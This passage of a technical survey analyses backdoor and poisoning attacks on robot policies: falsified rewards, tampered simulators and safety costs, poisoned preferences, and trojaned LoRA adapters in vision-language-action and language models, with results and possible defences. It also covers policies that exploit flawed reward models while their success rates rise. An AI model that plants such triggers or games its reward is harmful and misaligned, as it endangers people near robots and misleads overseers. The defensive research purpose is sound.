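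The guarantee requires the defender to know how actions lead to new states and to know the attacker's margin or an upper limit on it. It also requires the attacker to have made the smallest possible change. In the example, an attacker who pushed B ahead by 2 would defeat a learner that expected a margin of 1, because the learner would treat the larger gap as genuine. Someone who edits cost code has no reason to keep the change that small. The added term $-0.2x$ would also escape the defence because the robot on the line chooses from a continuous range of movements. Its best action has rivals arbitrarily close to it in value, so there is no fixed margin for a defender to recognise.

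## Poisoned rewards and reward models in policy fine-tuning

In linear control, a falsified cost changes the robot's goal all the time, whereas false rewards can also teach a neural-network policy to misbehave only when a trigger is present. An attacker with access to the training record picks a small share of its steps, adds the trigger to what the robot saw, and alters the reward so that a chosen target action looks best. The network learns from these steps that the target action earns a high reward when the trigger is in view, and it learns the intended task from the rest. Poisoned demonstrations show the policy which action to copy, while altered rewards lead it to find the action itself.

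### Fixed and outcome-dependent rewards

The simplest form of reward poisoning uses fixed amounts. In TrojDRL, an early attack, a triggered step earns +1 if the policy takes the target action and −1 otherwise. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) gives two small examples in which no fixed amount $c$ works. In one, a robot that ignores the trigger receives a penalty of $c$ but survives, meets the trigger again at every later step, and can collect $c$ each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later rewards are worth $9c$, while obeying the trigger is worth only $c$. Raising $c$ increases both in proportion, so ignoring the trigger remains the better choice.

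In the other example, the robot can reach its goal by a short path or a long one. The long path has more steps, so it gives the robot more chances to encounter the trigger and collect $c$, and a learner that discounts the future only slightly learns to prefer it. The backdoor then lowers the robot's ordinary performance, which its owner might notice.

SleeperNets, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues propose instead, waits until a run is over. By then the attacker can see how the run turned out and estimate how much reward followed each step. Write $V(s')$ for the value of the state after a triggered step, $\gamma$ for the discount factor and $\tilde r$ for the false reward. The attacker chooses $\tilde r$ so that

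$$\tilde r+\gamma V(s')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{for the target action}\\ 0 & \text{for any other action}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the rewards from the rest of the run add up to 40 after discounting. The attacker then sets the false reward to −39 for the target action and −40 for any other, which brings the totals to 1 and 0. The total now depends only on whether the policy chose the target action, whatever happens afterward. Such a low total at a triggered step would teach the policy to avoid whatever led up to it, so the attacker also raises the reward of the previous step to make up the difference.

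These two corrections make the proof possible. In a triggered state, the value of any policy equals the probability that it takes the target action, so only a policy that always takes that action is optimal. In a state without the trigger, the changes cancel, and every policy has the same value as under the original rewards. The best policy for the original task therefore remains the best wherever the trigger is absent.

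The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs in ordinary operation, that the attacker knows the exact value of every state, and that training finds the best policy for the rewards it receives. The last two assumptions rarely hold for a deep policy. In practice, the attacker makes noisy estimates of state values from the later rewards of a single run, and PPO may stop well short of the optimum.

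Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on PPO in six simulated tasks. To measure attack success, they added the trigger to every observation of an ordinary run and recorded how often the policy chose the target action. Clean return is the reward the poisoned policy earned without the trigger, as a share of what an unpoisoned policy earned.

| Task | Limit on poisoning rate | Attack success, fixed rewards | Attack success, SleeperNets | Clean return, SleeperNets |
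|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (Atari game) | 0.03% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Q*bert (Atari game) | 0.03% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Car racing | 0.5% | 73.0% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Highway merging | 0.5% | 57.2% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Robot car with range sensors | 0.5% | 86.7% | 100% | 96.5% |

The paper's headline figure is a poisoning rate below 0.05%, but only the two Atari games and the trading task had poisoning limits that low, and fixed rewards worked nearly as well on those tasks. The three driving tasks, which are closest to robotics, had a limit of 0.5%, or one step in 200. On highway merging, SleeperNets had a 95.1% attack success rate with a limit of 0.25%, but only 1.1% with a limit of 0.1%.

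The clean returns are also uncertain. Each is an average over three training runs, and the standard deviation for the robot car was 25 percentage points. A return of 96.5% could mean that the robot was slightly slower or failed a few more times, so it does not directly give the clean success rate.

### Rewards within the normal range

A reward of −39 is easy to spot when unpoisoned rewards lie between 0 and 1. In Q*bert, which has that range, the SleeperNets and TrojDRL attacks produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) points out that a simple rule that flags any reward outside the unpoisoned range catches such attacks without false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip or rescale rewards, which can erase the falsification before it has any effect.

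Poisoning is harder when the attacker keeps rewards within the range. Suppose one action earns 1 at every later step, while the target action ends the run with no reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first action is worth 99, so a false reward of 1 for the target action is too small to make the policy prefer it. Some earlier attacks forced the policy to take the target action during training, but this doesn't help because the policy then learns how badly the action turns out.

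Their attack, Q-Incept, finds steps where the robot took a good action, adds the trigger, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The policy then credits the target action with the results of the good one. In the example above, the target action appears to be worth 100, which is the 99 that the other action earned plus a false reward of 1.

Q-Incept's attack success rate was 100% on five of seven tasks, at poisoning rates between 0.1% and 0.3%. It was 93.2% in a simulation of network defence at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 61.6% on highway merging at 10%. SleeperNets reached only 1.5% on highway merging at the same poisoning rate and with its rewards limited to the same range. Without the replaced actions, Q-Incept's success on network defence fell below 5%, so on that task the replaced actions matter far more than the false rewards. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that highway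 merging is hard to poison partly because its unpoisoned rewards are never negative, so the attacker cannot penalise a policy that ignores the trigger.

The sparse success rewards common in robot fine-tuning give less protection than their narrow range suggests. If the robot can earn at most 1 in an untampered run, a single false reward of 1 for the target action is at least as good as anything it could earn by ignoring the trigger, so the attacker does not need to replace any actions. But an untampered run ends when the robot earns the 1, so a reward of 1 in the middle of a run reveals the tampering to anyone who keeps complete records. Replaced actions also leave evidence. In a simulator without randomness, replaying the recorded actions from the same start should reproduce the recorded run, but after a Q-Incept attack it would not.

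### Altering the simulator instead of the reward

SleeperNets and Q-Incept both need write access to the training record. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who only publishes a simulator. The victim computes the reward separately, and the attacker can neither see nor change it.

The attack, called Daze, trains the policy to obey a trigger by changing what happens after the policy acts. If the trigger appears and the policy picks any action other than the target action, the simulator ignores the policy's commands for several steps and carries out random actions instead, which usually lowers the unaltered reward. If the policy picks the target action, the simulator does not execute it, and the run continues as though the trigger had never appeared, so obeying the trigger does not reduce the reward during training. Every reward is correct for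 what happened in the simulator, so reviewing the reward code or searching for outliers finds nothing wrong.

As long as acting at random is never the best strategy, the best policy in the altered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears, and is also the best policy for the unaltered task. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Daze achieved attack success rates of 92.4% to 98.5% on three simulated control tasks with continuous actions. An action counted as a success if every component was within 0.2 of the target. Clean return fell by about 6% on one task and did not fall on the other two. SleeperNets reached at most 7.5% attack success on these tasks, but its original version handles only discrete actions, so Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt it.

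They then trained two policies on depth-camera images and moved them to physical robots. A TurtleBot2, a small wheeled robot, had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, and a Fetch, a larger mobile robot with an arm, had to carry a ball to a table. With the trigger present, the TurtleBot2 accelerated into the other robot, and the Fetch turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. As far as they know, this is the first time a reinforcement-learning backdoor has caused harmful behaviour on real hardware. The attack success rates for these tasks, 92.3% and 93.2%, were measured in simulation. The hardware results are individual runs, which show that the backdoor can still work on a physical robot but not how often it does.

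Fine-tuning an adapter in simulation is open to the same attack. If the simulator and the reward come in one public package, as in the PPO experiment on OpenVLA, checking only the reward would miss an attack like Daze. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can read. They also warn that an attacker could hide the random actions among the random disturbances that simulators often add to make policies robust. A more direct test would compare the actions the policy commanded with the motions the simulator produced, since Daze makes them differ.

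All three attacks used policies trained for a single task and were designed to produce one fixed action. Their results do not show whether a backdoor is easier or harder to create in an adapter, whose base model can already do part of the task and recognise many possible triggers.

### Safety costs

A robot may have to respect a safety limit as well as complete its task. Constrained reinforcement learning uses a separate signal for each. The reward measures progress on the task, and a safety cost counts violations, such as entering a hazard zone. Unlike the cost function in earlier sections, this cost is not the reward with its sign reversed. With $J_r$ for the expected total reward, $J_c$ for the expected total safety cost and $\kappa$ for the limit, training looks for

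$$\max_{\phi}\ J_r(\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\phi)\le\kappa$$

A common method combines the two in a single objective,

$$J_r(\phi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\phi)-\kappa\big),\qquad \lambda\ge0$$

and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during training. The weight rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare. The same formulation applies to a VLA if $\phi$ stands for the weights of its adapter. The adapter then learns about safety only through the term that contains $J_c$.

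An attacker who can change the safety cost can make a policy unsafe without changing the reward. If the reported costs are half the true ones, a policy that appears to meet a limit of 25 can have a true cost of 50. The robot may also do better at its task, because the limit was restricting it. The baseline policies in *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) give an idea of the size of this effect. In the paper's simulation, a car had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Ordinary PPO, which ignores the safety cost, earned a reward of 31.9 at a cost of 65.8. Three constrained methods earned between 15.3 and 21.6, at costs between 20.1 and 32.2, so a team that looked only at the reward would prefer the unsafe PPO policy.

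The attack in *PNAct* does not falsify the cost. Its attacker controls the whole training process and hands over a finished policy, as a contractor might. The attacker starts with one policy that respects the limit and one that ignores it, then trains a third to imitate the safe policy in ordinary scenes and the unsafe one when the trigger is present. The trigger is a particular arrangement of vases in the room. Guo and colleagues tested three simulated robots with a cost limit of 25. These results come from the versions with the most triggered training, all using the same method to produce the safe policy:

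| Robot | Reward without trigger | Cost without trigger | Reward with trigger | Cost with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 16.6 | 20.8 | 23.6 | 35.8 |
| Point | 21.0 | 22.9 | 24.3 | 55.2 |
| Ant (four legs) | 32.7 | 22.7 | 54.0 | 41.7 |

They call an attack effective if the average cost with the trigger exceeds both the limit and the average cost without it. They call it stealthy if the cost without the trigger stays within the limit and the trigger does not lower the reward. The attacks met both definitions in 40 of 45 settings. However, the definitions do not account for random variation, which is large in these tasks. In one of the 40 settings, the average cost over 100 runs was 24.99 without the trigger and 25.78 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

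The trigger raised the reward in 44 of the 45 settings. A monitor that tracked only task performance would therefore show an improvement while the robot drove through hazards.

### Reward models trained on video

The rewards above come from formulas that use the state of a simulator. On a real robot, a person or a model has to judge from camera images whether the drawer is open. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains two reward models for this purpose, with four and eight billion parameters. Each takes the instruction and the video of a complete run, and outputs a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion).

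The larger model had the lowest average error of the 22 models they compared, 0.67 points on this scale. They then used it to improve a policy on a real robot arm. Success rose from 5% to 50% on moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, success reached 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the improvements are too large to attribute to chance. Since a reward model of this kind can change what a robot does, its errors matter.

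An attacker could tamper with the training data at several points. Most available robot videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues used them to create examples of failure. A chain of language models described a successful video and wrote other instructions that the video would not satisfy. The researchers also created examples by cutting videos short. An automatic check filtered the results. People verified all 2,831 test examples, but not the 45,072 training examples.

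Removing these manufactured failures raised the smaller model's average error from 0.85 to 1.45. On runs from RoboArena, one of the two data sources, the error barely changed, at 0.81 with them and 0.80 without. A reward model can therefore appear accurate when tested on a familiar source but be badly wrong about other robots and scenes. Tampering that affected only one kind of task would be even easier to miss in an average.

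### Misleading rewards without an attacker

A reward model that has not been poisoned can also change what a robot pursues, even as the robot's success rate rises. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *CriticHack* with a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper drawer was already partly open. They fine-tuned a diffusion policy, which produces motions by removing noise in steps, using scores from Robometer, another reward model that judges video. They also trained policies on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. A wrong-object failure is a run in which the robot opens the upper drawer further and does not complete its task.

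In simulation, the policy started at 17.2% success and 14.1% wrong-object failures. On a physical arm it started at 10.8% and 8.3%.

| Reward used in training | Change in success, simulation (points) | Change in wrong-object failures, simulation (points) | Success, physical arm | Wrong-object failures, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | not tested | not tested |
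| Simulator's completion record | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The policies trained with Robometer and RoboReward would have passed a check of success alone, because their success rates improved. The usual test of a reward model would not have helped either. Robometer scores a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but this drops to 54%, close to chance, when the failure is a wrong-object one. The overall figure is still high because only about a sixth of the starting policy's failures are wrong-object failures.

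Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for the best policy that stays close to its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $r(\tau)$ the score of a rollout $\tau$, the new policy is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\ \propto\ \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from where it started. When training moves the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over the rollouts it competes with. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all rollouts together 0.32. Most failures achieve very little and score close to zero, so successes and wrong-object failures both grow at their expense. The reward model does not have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen.

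In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. Before training, Luo and colleagues used the formula to predict which of three set-ups would go wrong. In the one they flagged, the share of runs in which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, while in the other two it fell to zero. One of the safe set-ups was identical to the flagged one except that the two cubes were swapped. An attacker who controlled only the layout of the training scenes might therefore be able to exploit an existing flaw in the reward model.

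The same comparison of scores can serve as a check before training. It takes between 120 and 512 rollouts of the starting policy, while one training run takes 5,040. It was correct in all nine cases, seven of them predicted in advance. But the tester has to decide which wrong outcomes to label, so a check for wrong drawers will not reveal a preference for harder grips.

The last row of the table shows the results of a repair. After each run, the simulator puts every object that the instruction does not mention back where it started, then renders the images again for Robometer to score. Opening the wrong drawer therefore earns no reward. The repair works only for training in simulation, although the resulting policy kept its advantage on the physical arm.

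These results also make tampering harder to prove. If a fine-tuned robot starts reaching for the wrong objects, the cause could as easily be a blind spot in a reward model that nobody tampered with as an attack. An investigator would have to repeat the training with a trusted copy of the same reward model to tell which it was.

### Poisoned preferences

Robometer learns partly by comparing runs, as many reward models do. Someone sees two runs and says which is better, and training finds scores that fit the answers. In the usual model, the probability that run A beats run B depends only on the difference between their scores:

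$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

An attacker can poison such a reward model by reversing some of the answers. Suppose a robot can pick up a cup gently or roughly, and both ways complete the task. If honest judges prefer the gentle grip in 55 of 100 comparisons, its fitted score is 0.2 higher. If the attacker reverses ten of those 55 answers, only 45 favour the gentle grip, and the rough grip scores 0.2 higher instead. If such comparisons make up 1% of the data, the attacker has changed 0.1% of it.

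Fine-tuning can then amplify the difference. Suppose the starting policy uses each grip half the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula from the drawer experiment gives a policy that uses the gentle grip in 88% of runs under the honest scores and the rough grip in 88% of runs under the poisoned ones. The success rate is the same in both cases.

Such an attack needs few reversed comparisons only when judges are nearly indifferent between the two outcomes. If they had preferred the gentle grip in 95 of 100 comparisons, the attacker would have had to reverse more than 45. The starting policy must also produce the unwanted behaviour occasionally, since the formula can only make existing behaviour more or less common. The reward model must be able to distinguish the two outcomes as well. Robometer often fails to identify which drawer an instruction refers to, so it might not detect a firmer grip.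 In a real reward model, all comparisons also share one network, so honest answers about other tasks could reduce the effect of the poisoning on the score.

The experiments with RoboReward and Robometer involved no attacker and used diffusion policies, so they don't measure how well a deliberately poisoned reward model would steer a VLA.

### Scoring modules on a fixed policy

A reward model can also be used to train a small component while the policy stays fixed. In the real-robot experiment with RoboReward, the diffusion policy was unchanged, and training adjusted only the choice of noise fed into it. Luo and colleagues also froze the policy, and trained a selector to choose one of 24 fixed noise inputs, each producing different motions. Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 training runs. In two of the runs, the selector favored the highest-scoring inputs so strongly that wrong-object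 failures dominated and success fell.

These selectors learn from a reward during training. A robot can also store the scoring model onboard, use it to score several candidate actions at each moment, and carry out the best one. The cost function and the add-on module are then the same file. An attacker who replaces that file immediately changes the robot's objective. This requires no training run, so there are no training rewards to inspect, and comparing the policy's own weights with a trusted copy would show no difference.

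## Backdoors trained into adapters

A LoRA adapter is another small file that an attacker can replace, and it changes the policy itself instead of the scores that guide it. Even the smallest adapter has room for a backdoor. At rank 1, the product $BA$ in the LoRA formula is a single column times a single row. Write it as $s\,b\,a^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors of length 1 and the number $s$ sets the strength. A layer with pretrained weights $W_0$ then turns its input $x$ into

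$$W_0x+s\,b\,(a\cdot x)$$

The projection $a\cdot x$ measures how much of the input lies along $a$, and the adapter pushes the layer's output in direction $b$ by $s$ times that amount. Suppose $s=5$ and the layer's normal output has a length of about 1. An ordinary scene with a projection of 0.02 produces a push of length 0.1, which hardly changes the output. If the trigger raises the projection to 1, the push has length 5, about five times as long as the normal output.

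The attacker needs a direction $a$ along which ordinary inputs rarely have a large component, and wide layers have many such directions. If a layer's inputs are 4,096-dimensional vectors of length 1 that point in random directions, their projection on any fixed $a$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Real inputs are less evenly spread, but their projections on many directions are still close to zero.

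This is a linear idealisation of one layer. A VLA has dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, and later layers may damp or amplify the adapter's effect. Training also learns $a$ and $b$ from examples, and may produce a direction that some harmless scenes share with the trigger, in which case those scenes would set off the backdoor too.

The same arithmetic applies without a trigger. If every input has a projection of 0.5 on some direction, an adapter aligned with that direction shifts every output by 2.5 along $b$. The robot experiments below all test triggered behaviour, so they do not measure how well an adapter can encode a constant preference.

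### What the trigger makes the robot do

Published attacks on VLAs differ in how much control the trigger gives the attacker. *BadVLA* (2025) makes the robot fail at its task. GoBA (2025) uses a physical object to divert the robot to a different goal. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) triggers a single action, the opening of the gripper. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier attacks and adds a new one, BackdoorVLA, which makes the robot carry out a whole trajectory that the attacker chose in advance. The GoBA figures below come from *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reran the attack with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned.

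| Attack | Models, tested on LIBERO | Poisoning rate | Clean success (untampered policy) | Attack success | Where the poison sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | OpenVLA | None given; the attacker runs the training | 95.9% (97.1%) | Every triggered run failed | LoRA weights |
| GoBA, rerun | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5 | 1% | 82.4% (91.2%) | 13.0% | The same trained weights as the clean tasks |
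| DropVLA | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial only | 0.31% | 99.2% of the untampered rate | 98.7% | LoRA weights |
| BackdoorVLA | OpenVLA; SpatialVLA; π0-fast | 4% | 87.6%; 61.0%; 75.5% | 75.4%; 51.6%; 48.2% | LoRA weights |

BadVLA comes closest to the rank-one picture. Its attacker is a training service that works on a customer's model. The service first trains a rank-4 adapter on the layer that passes visual features to the language model. This adapter barely changes the features of ordinary images but pushes those of triggered images away from them. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The service then freezes that layer and trains the rest of the model with a rank-8 adapter on only clean demonstrations, none of which shows a harmful action. Because the rest of the model is never trained on the displaced features, it cannot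 turn them into sensible actions. The arm starts normally, then drifts from its path and fails to grasp.

The table gives BadVLA's results with a small block of pixels as the trigger. The published attack success rate for that trigger is 98.3%, but this is not a share of trials. With $p$ for clean success, $p_{\text{trig}}$ for success when the trigger is present and a superscript 0 for the untampered policy, the formula is

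$$\left(1-\frac{p_{\text{trig}}}{p^0_{\text{trig}}}\right)\cdot\frac{p}{p^0}$$

with a cap at 1. On LIBERO-Long, the backdoored policy never succeeded with the trigger and kept 95.0% clean success against 96.7%, so it scored 98.2%. The success rates move in steps of 1.7 points, which suggests about 60 runs per suite. A loss of a few points in clean success would be hard to tell from chance. Tests on SpatialVLA in another simulator gave 70% clean success and no successes with the trigger, apparently from only ten runs per task.

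Others have since repeated the BadVLA attack. Li and colleagues measured average failure rates of at least 98% on three VLAs, and Huang and colleagues, who poisoned 1% of the data, measured 67% to 91% on four. Ordinary failures inflate these rates. In Huang and colleagues' study, an untampered OpenVLA failed in 32% of runs with the trigger in view. BadVLA also makes a robot fail at its task without giving it a different objective, so it is of little use to an attacker who wants one.

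GoBA gives the robot a new goal, which in the rerun was to pick up the trigger object and put it on a plate, whatever the instruction. The trigger disrupted the instructed task in 73% to 94% of runs, depending on the model, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 13%. It nearly always reached for the trigger object. With OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of continuous motion, half of all LIBERO-Spatial runs failed after the robot lifted the object but before it released it. The few poisoned demonstrations taught the robot how to begin the attacker's task but often not how to finish it. Higher poisoning rates improve the attack, though they often lower the success rate when the trigger is absent, so GoBA can do better than the 13% it reached with sparse poisoning.

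Xu and colleagues' attack requires much less of the policy. When the trigger appears, the gripper opens and drops whatever it holds. Most tasks include opening the gripper, so the policy already knows the movement and only has to learn to make it when the trigger appears. That probably explains why it was enough to poison 0.31% of the 432 training demonstrations, which is one or two of them. The trigger was a coloured mark that appeared in the camera image once the robot had lifted the object, and an attack counted as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of simulated time.

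The backdoor depended on the mark's position in the image. Moving the mark from the corner to the centre cut attack success from 99.5% to 0.5%, while changing its shape, size or opacity made no difference. On a physical arm, the camera's view shifts as the robot moves, so a stationary object on the table changes position in the image. With 4% of demonstrations poisoned, the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials on a physical arm. Li and colleagues also report 20% for the same attack under its earlier name, TabVLA. The tasks and number of trials match, so this is probably the same experiment rather than an independent confirmation.

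A trigger word in the instruction was less reliable than a mark in the image. Xu and colleagues found that the word worked every time at a 5% poisoning rate. At 1.25%, average attack success was 67%, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points over three training runs. Those numbers would fit two runs that learned the trigger almost perfectly and one that did not learn it at all. The results at 0.31% would fit one run in three learning it. Someone who tests a single training run could therefore conclude that a word trigger at these low poisoning rates is harmless, or that it always works, depending on the random seed.

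### Whole trajectories and the rank of the adapter

BackdoorVLA uses an object and a word together as its trigger. Each poisoned demonstration pairs them with a complete action sequence taken at random from elsewhere in the benchmark. The word was the stronger trigger. Averaged over the three models, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time with the word alone, 46.2% with the object alone, and 58.4% with both. This does not necessarily contradict the results for DropVLA, because Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of the demonstrations, close to the rate at which Xu and colleagues also found words reliable.

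Long tasks were the hardest to hijack, with average attack success of 28% on LIBERO-Long compared with 82% on LIBERO-Object. The policy's own skill limits the attack, since a robot that struggles with its own long tasks can hardly carry out an attacker's. After this poisoning, SpatialVLA completed only 19% of the ordinary tasks in LIBERO-Long. Li and colleagues do not include an untampered policy's scores in this comparison, so the clean success rates alone do not show how much the backdoor reduced performance on ordinary tasks. They also give two averages for π0-fast, 48% and 43%.

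On OpenVLA, raising the poisoning rate from 2% to 4% increased average attack success from 61% to 75%, but raising it to 10% increased success only to 76%. Longer training first strengthened the backdoor and then weakened it, perhaps because the far more numerous clean demonstrations gradually overrode it. On a physical arm running π0-fast, the robot followed the attacker's trajectory in half of the triggered trials, and its clean success rate was 60%.

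Li and colleagues also compared adapters of ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 on LIBERO-Object. Attack success and clean success both rose with rank, and they chose 32 for their other experiments. In this test, limiting the rank would have weakened the backdoor but also made the robot worse at its ordinary tasks. BadVLA needed only ranks 4 and 8. As with ordinary skills, harder behaviour probably needs a higher rank, so producing a new sequence of movements in many different scenes would need a higher rank than pushing features away from their usual place.

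In three of these four attacks, the backdoor starts out in removable LoRA weights, but the attacker need not be the one who trains them. In DropVLA and BackdoorVLA, the attacker only has to slip altered demonstrations into the data, and an honest team then trains the backdoor into its own adapter. Checking who made the adapter file would not reveal the tampering.

### When clean and poisoned examples conflict

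Why does sparse poisoning work so well for a gripper and so badly for a whole task? Part of the answer may lie in how the two kinds of examples interact during training. Each training step moves the weights against a gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest. Let $g_c$ be the gradient from clean examples, $g_t$ the gradient from poisoned ones, $w$ the poisoning rate and $\eta$ the step size. If both kinds of examples train one adapter, a step changes its weights by

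$$-\eta\,\big[(1-w)\,g_c+w\,g_t\big]$$

To a first approximation, this changes the error on poisoned examples by

$$-\eta\,\|g_t\|\,\big[w\,\|g_t\|+(1-w)\,\|g_c\|\cos\alpha\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients. When the cosine is negative, the clean examples push against the backdoor. Take a poisoning rate of 1%, a cosine of −0.1 and gradients of equal length 1. The bracket is then $0.01-0.099=-0.089$, so the error on poisoned examples grows and the policy unlearns the backdoor. To make progress, the poisoned gradient must be about ten times as long as the clean one. That can happen later in training, when the policy has mastered its ordinary tasks and their gradients have shrunk.

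In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this conflict between clean and poisoned gradients in the adapter weights of OpenVLA. During training on a version of BadVLA adapted to data poisoning, their cosine settled at about −0.4. Chen and colleagues regard the conflict as the root cause of failure in older attacks. On LIBERO-Spatial, a classic attack that pairs a visual patch with a fixed response achieved 0.8% attack success and reduced clean success to 4.5%. Their method adds a faint disturbance to the poisoned images so that the two gradients are nearly at right angles. With 5% of the data poisoned, it reached 83.5% attack success and 88.8% clean success.

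The conflict is real, but it does not easily explain why clean success collapsed. Under the same approximation, with a poisoning rate of 5% and a cosine of −0.4, clean learning continues unless the poisoned gradient is more than 47 times as long as the clean one. DropVLA and BackdoorVLA also count against a general rule, since both simply mix clean and poisoned demonstrations, and DropVLA kept almost all of its clean success. The behavior the attacker trains into the policy may matter more. As a baseline, *BadVLA* includes a simple attack that pairs the trigger with random actions, and clean success fell to zero in every suite. Random actions give the policy nothing consistent to learn, whereas DropVLA changes only the gripper command.

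Chen and colleagues also describe an attacker who edits the weights directly, for instance before sharing a LoRA file on a public site. This attacker finds neurons that ordinary tasks barely activate and trains the backdoor only in those neurons, which resembles choosing a direction $a$ that ordinary inputs seldom use. On LIBERO-Spatial, attack success was 72.5% and clean success 78.1%. Clean success was ten points lower than with the poisoned images, although freezing all the other weights should have preserved ordinary behaviour, perhaps because ordinary tasks depend on the chosen neurons more than their low activation suggests.

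### Two adapters and 1% poisoning

Huang and colleagues avoid much of the conflict by training two adapters on the same base model. One learns only from clean demonstrations, the other only from poisoned ones. Both stay active all the time. With $C$ for the clean adapter's weight change, $T$ for the trigger adapter's and $I$ for the identity matrix, a layer computes

$$(I+T)(W_0+C)\,x$$

apart from a constant term. The clean examples can no longer overwrite the trigger adapter, because they never update it. A further rule adjusts each update to the trigger adapter so that it does not increase the error on a reference set of clean examples. When one adapter learned from both kinds of data, the two gradients conflicted in 68% of comparisons, with an average cosine of −0.10. With the full method, they conflicted in 38%, and the average cosine rose to +0.09.

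The trigger was again an object that the robot had to pick up and put on a plate. At a poisoning rate of 1%, attack success averaged 78.2% over four models and four LIBERO suites, and was still 68.6% on LIBERO-Long. A rerun of BackdoorVLA averaged 15.5%. Clean success averaged 87.4%, which is 3.8 points below that of untampered policies. The untampered scores come from earlier publications, so small differences in the testing procedure could account for some of that gap.

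The two adapters explain only part of this result. Before training them, Huang and colleagues also adjusted the trigger object's appearance, size and position so that the unmodified policy already responded to it. Their tests with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial separate the two contributions:

| Trigger object | Adapters | Clean success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | Two, full method | 95.2% | 20.4% |
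| Adjusted | One, trained on mixed data | 89.2% | 68.8% |
| Adjusted | Two, without the other corrections | 89.4% | 74.6% |
| Adjusted | Two, full method | 95.2% | 86.4% |

Adjusting the object added 66 points of attack success, and replacing the single adapter with the full method added about 18. The full method also recovered six points of clean success, which makes the backdoor harder to notice. With the adjusted object, a single adapter was enough for a fairly reliable attack. An attacker who could only contribute demonstrations might therefore also succeed, if they had a public base model on which to prepare the object.

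The 1% poisoning rate needs careful interpretation for the same reason. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the model and decides how each demonstration trains it. Such an attacker could use as many poisoned demonstrations as they liked. A low poisoning rate matters most to an attacker who has to hide demonstrations in another team's data, and that attacker could not make the team train two separate adapters.

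On a physical arm running π0.5, the attack used two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. In 80 triggered trials, the robot failed its instructed task 72 times and completed the attacker's task 46 times. Without the trigger, the poisoned policy succeeded in 60.0% of trials, against 62.5% for the untampered policy. With 80 trials each, the difference has a standard error of nearly eight points, so the poisoning may have caused no loss in normal performance or a substantial one.

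When training is finished, the attacker merges both adapters into a single matrix,

$$W'=(I+T)(W_0+C)$$

and distributes the complete policy. This is the one attack here in which the poison certainly ends up in merged weights. Huang and colleagues point out that no separate adapter remains for anyone to remove, and most of the backdoor also survived further training on clean data. Merging hides less than it might seem to, however. Subtracting the original weights gives

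$$W'-W_0=C+T(W_0+C)$$

If each adapter has rank $r$, this difference has rank at most $2r$. An inspector with a trusted copy of $W_0$ can therefore recover a low-rank change, apart from rounding errors in the stored numbers, but the subtraction does not separate the backdoor from the useful skill.

### Backdoors in written commands

When a robot's language model only writes commands for other software, a backdoor can change the model's output without changing the robot's behavior. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) tested this with four language models of seven to nine billion parameters. The models sent driving commands through ROS 2, widely used software for passing messages between a robot's parts. In the paper's scenario, a user downloads a poisoned LoRA adapter and loads it as a separate file.

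Xie and Wei-Kocsis first trained the adapter to change the model's intermediate reasoning. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model wrote, for example, "Turn left" instead of "Move forward". The software then prompted the model for the final command in a fixed format, with numbers for speed, turning and duration. In this command the model followed the user's original request, and the robot moved correctly. They report that the planted reasoning did not reliably affect the final command, but they give no figure.

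They then poisoned the formatted command itself. The robot now turned left on the trigger in 83% of cases on average, both in simulation and on a small wheeled car. Accuracy on clean instructions stayed above 93%, compared with nearly 100% before the poisoning, so the backdoor may have lowered ordinary performance by several points. A second language model that checked each command against the instruction cut attack success to about 20%, but raised the robot's response time from less than one second to eight or nine.

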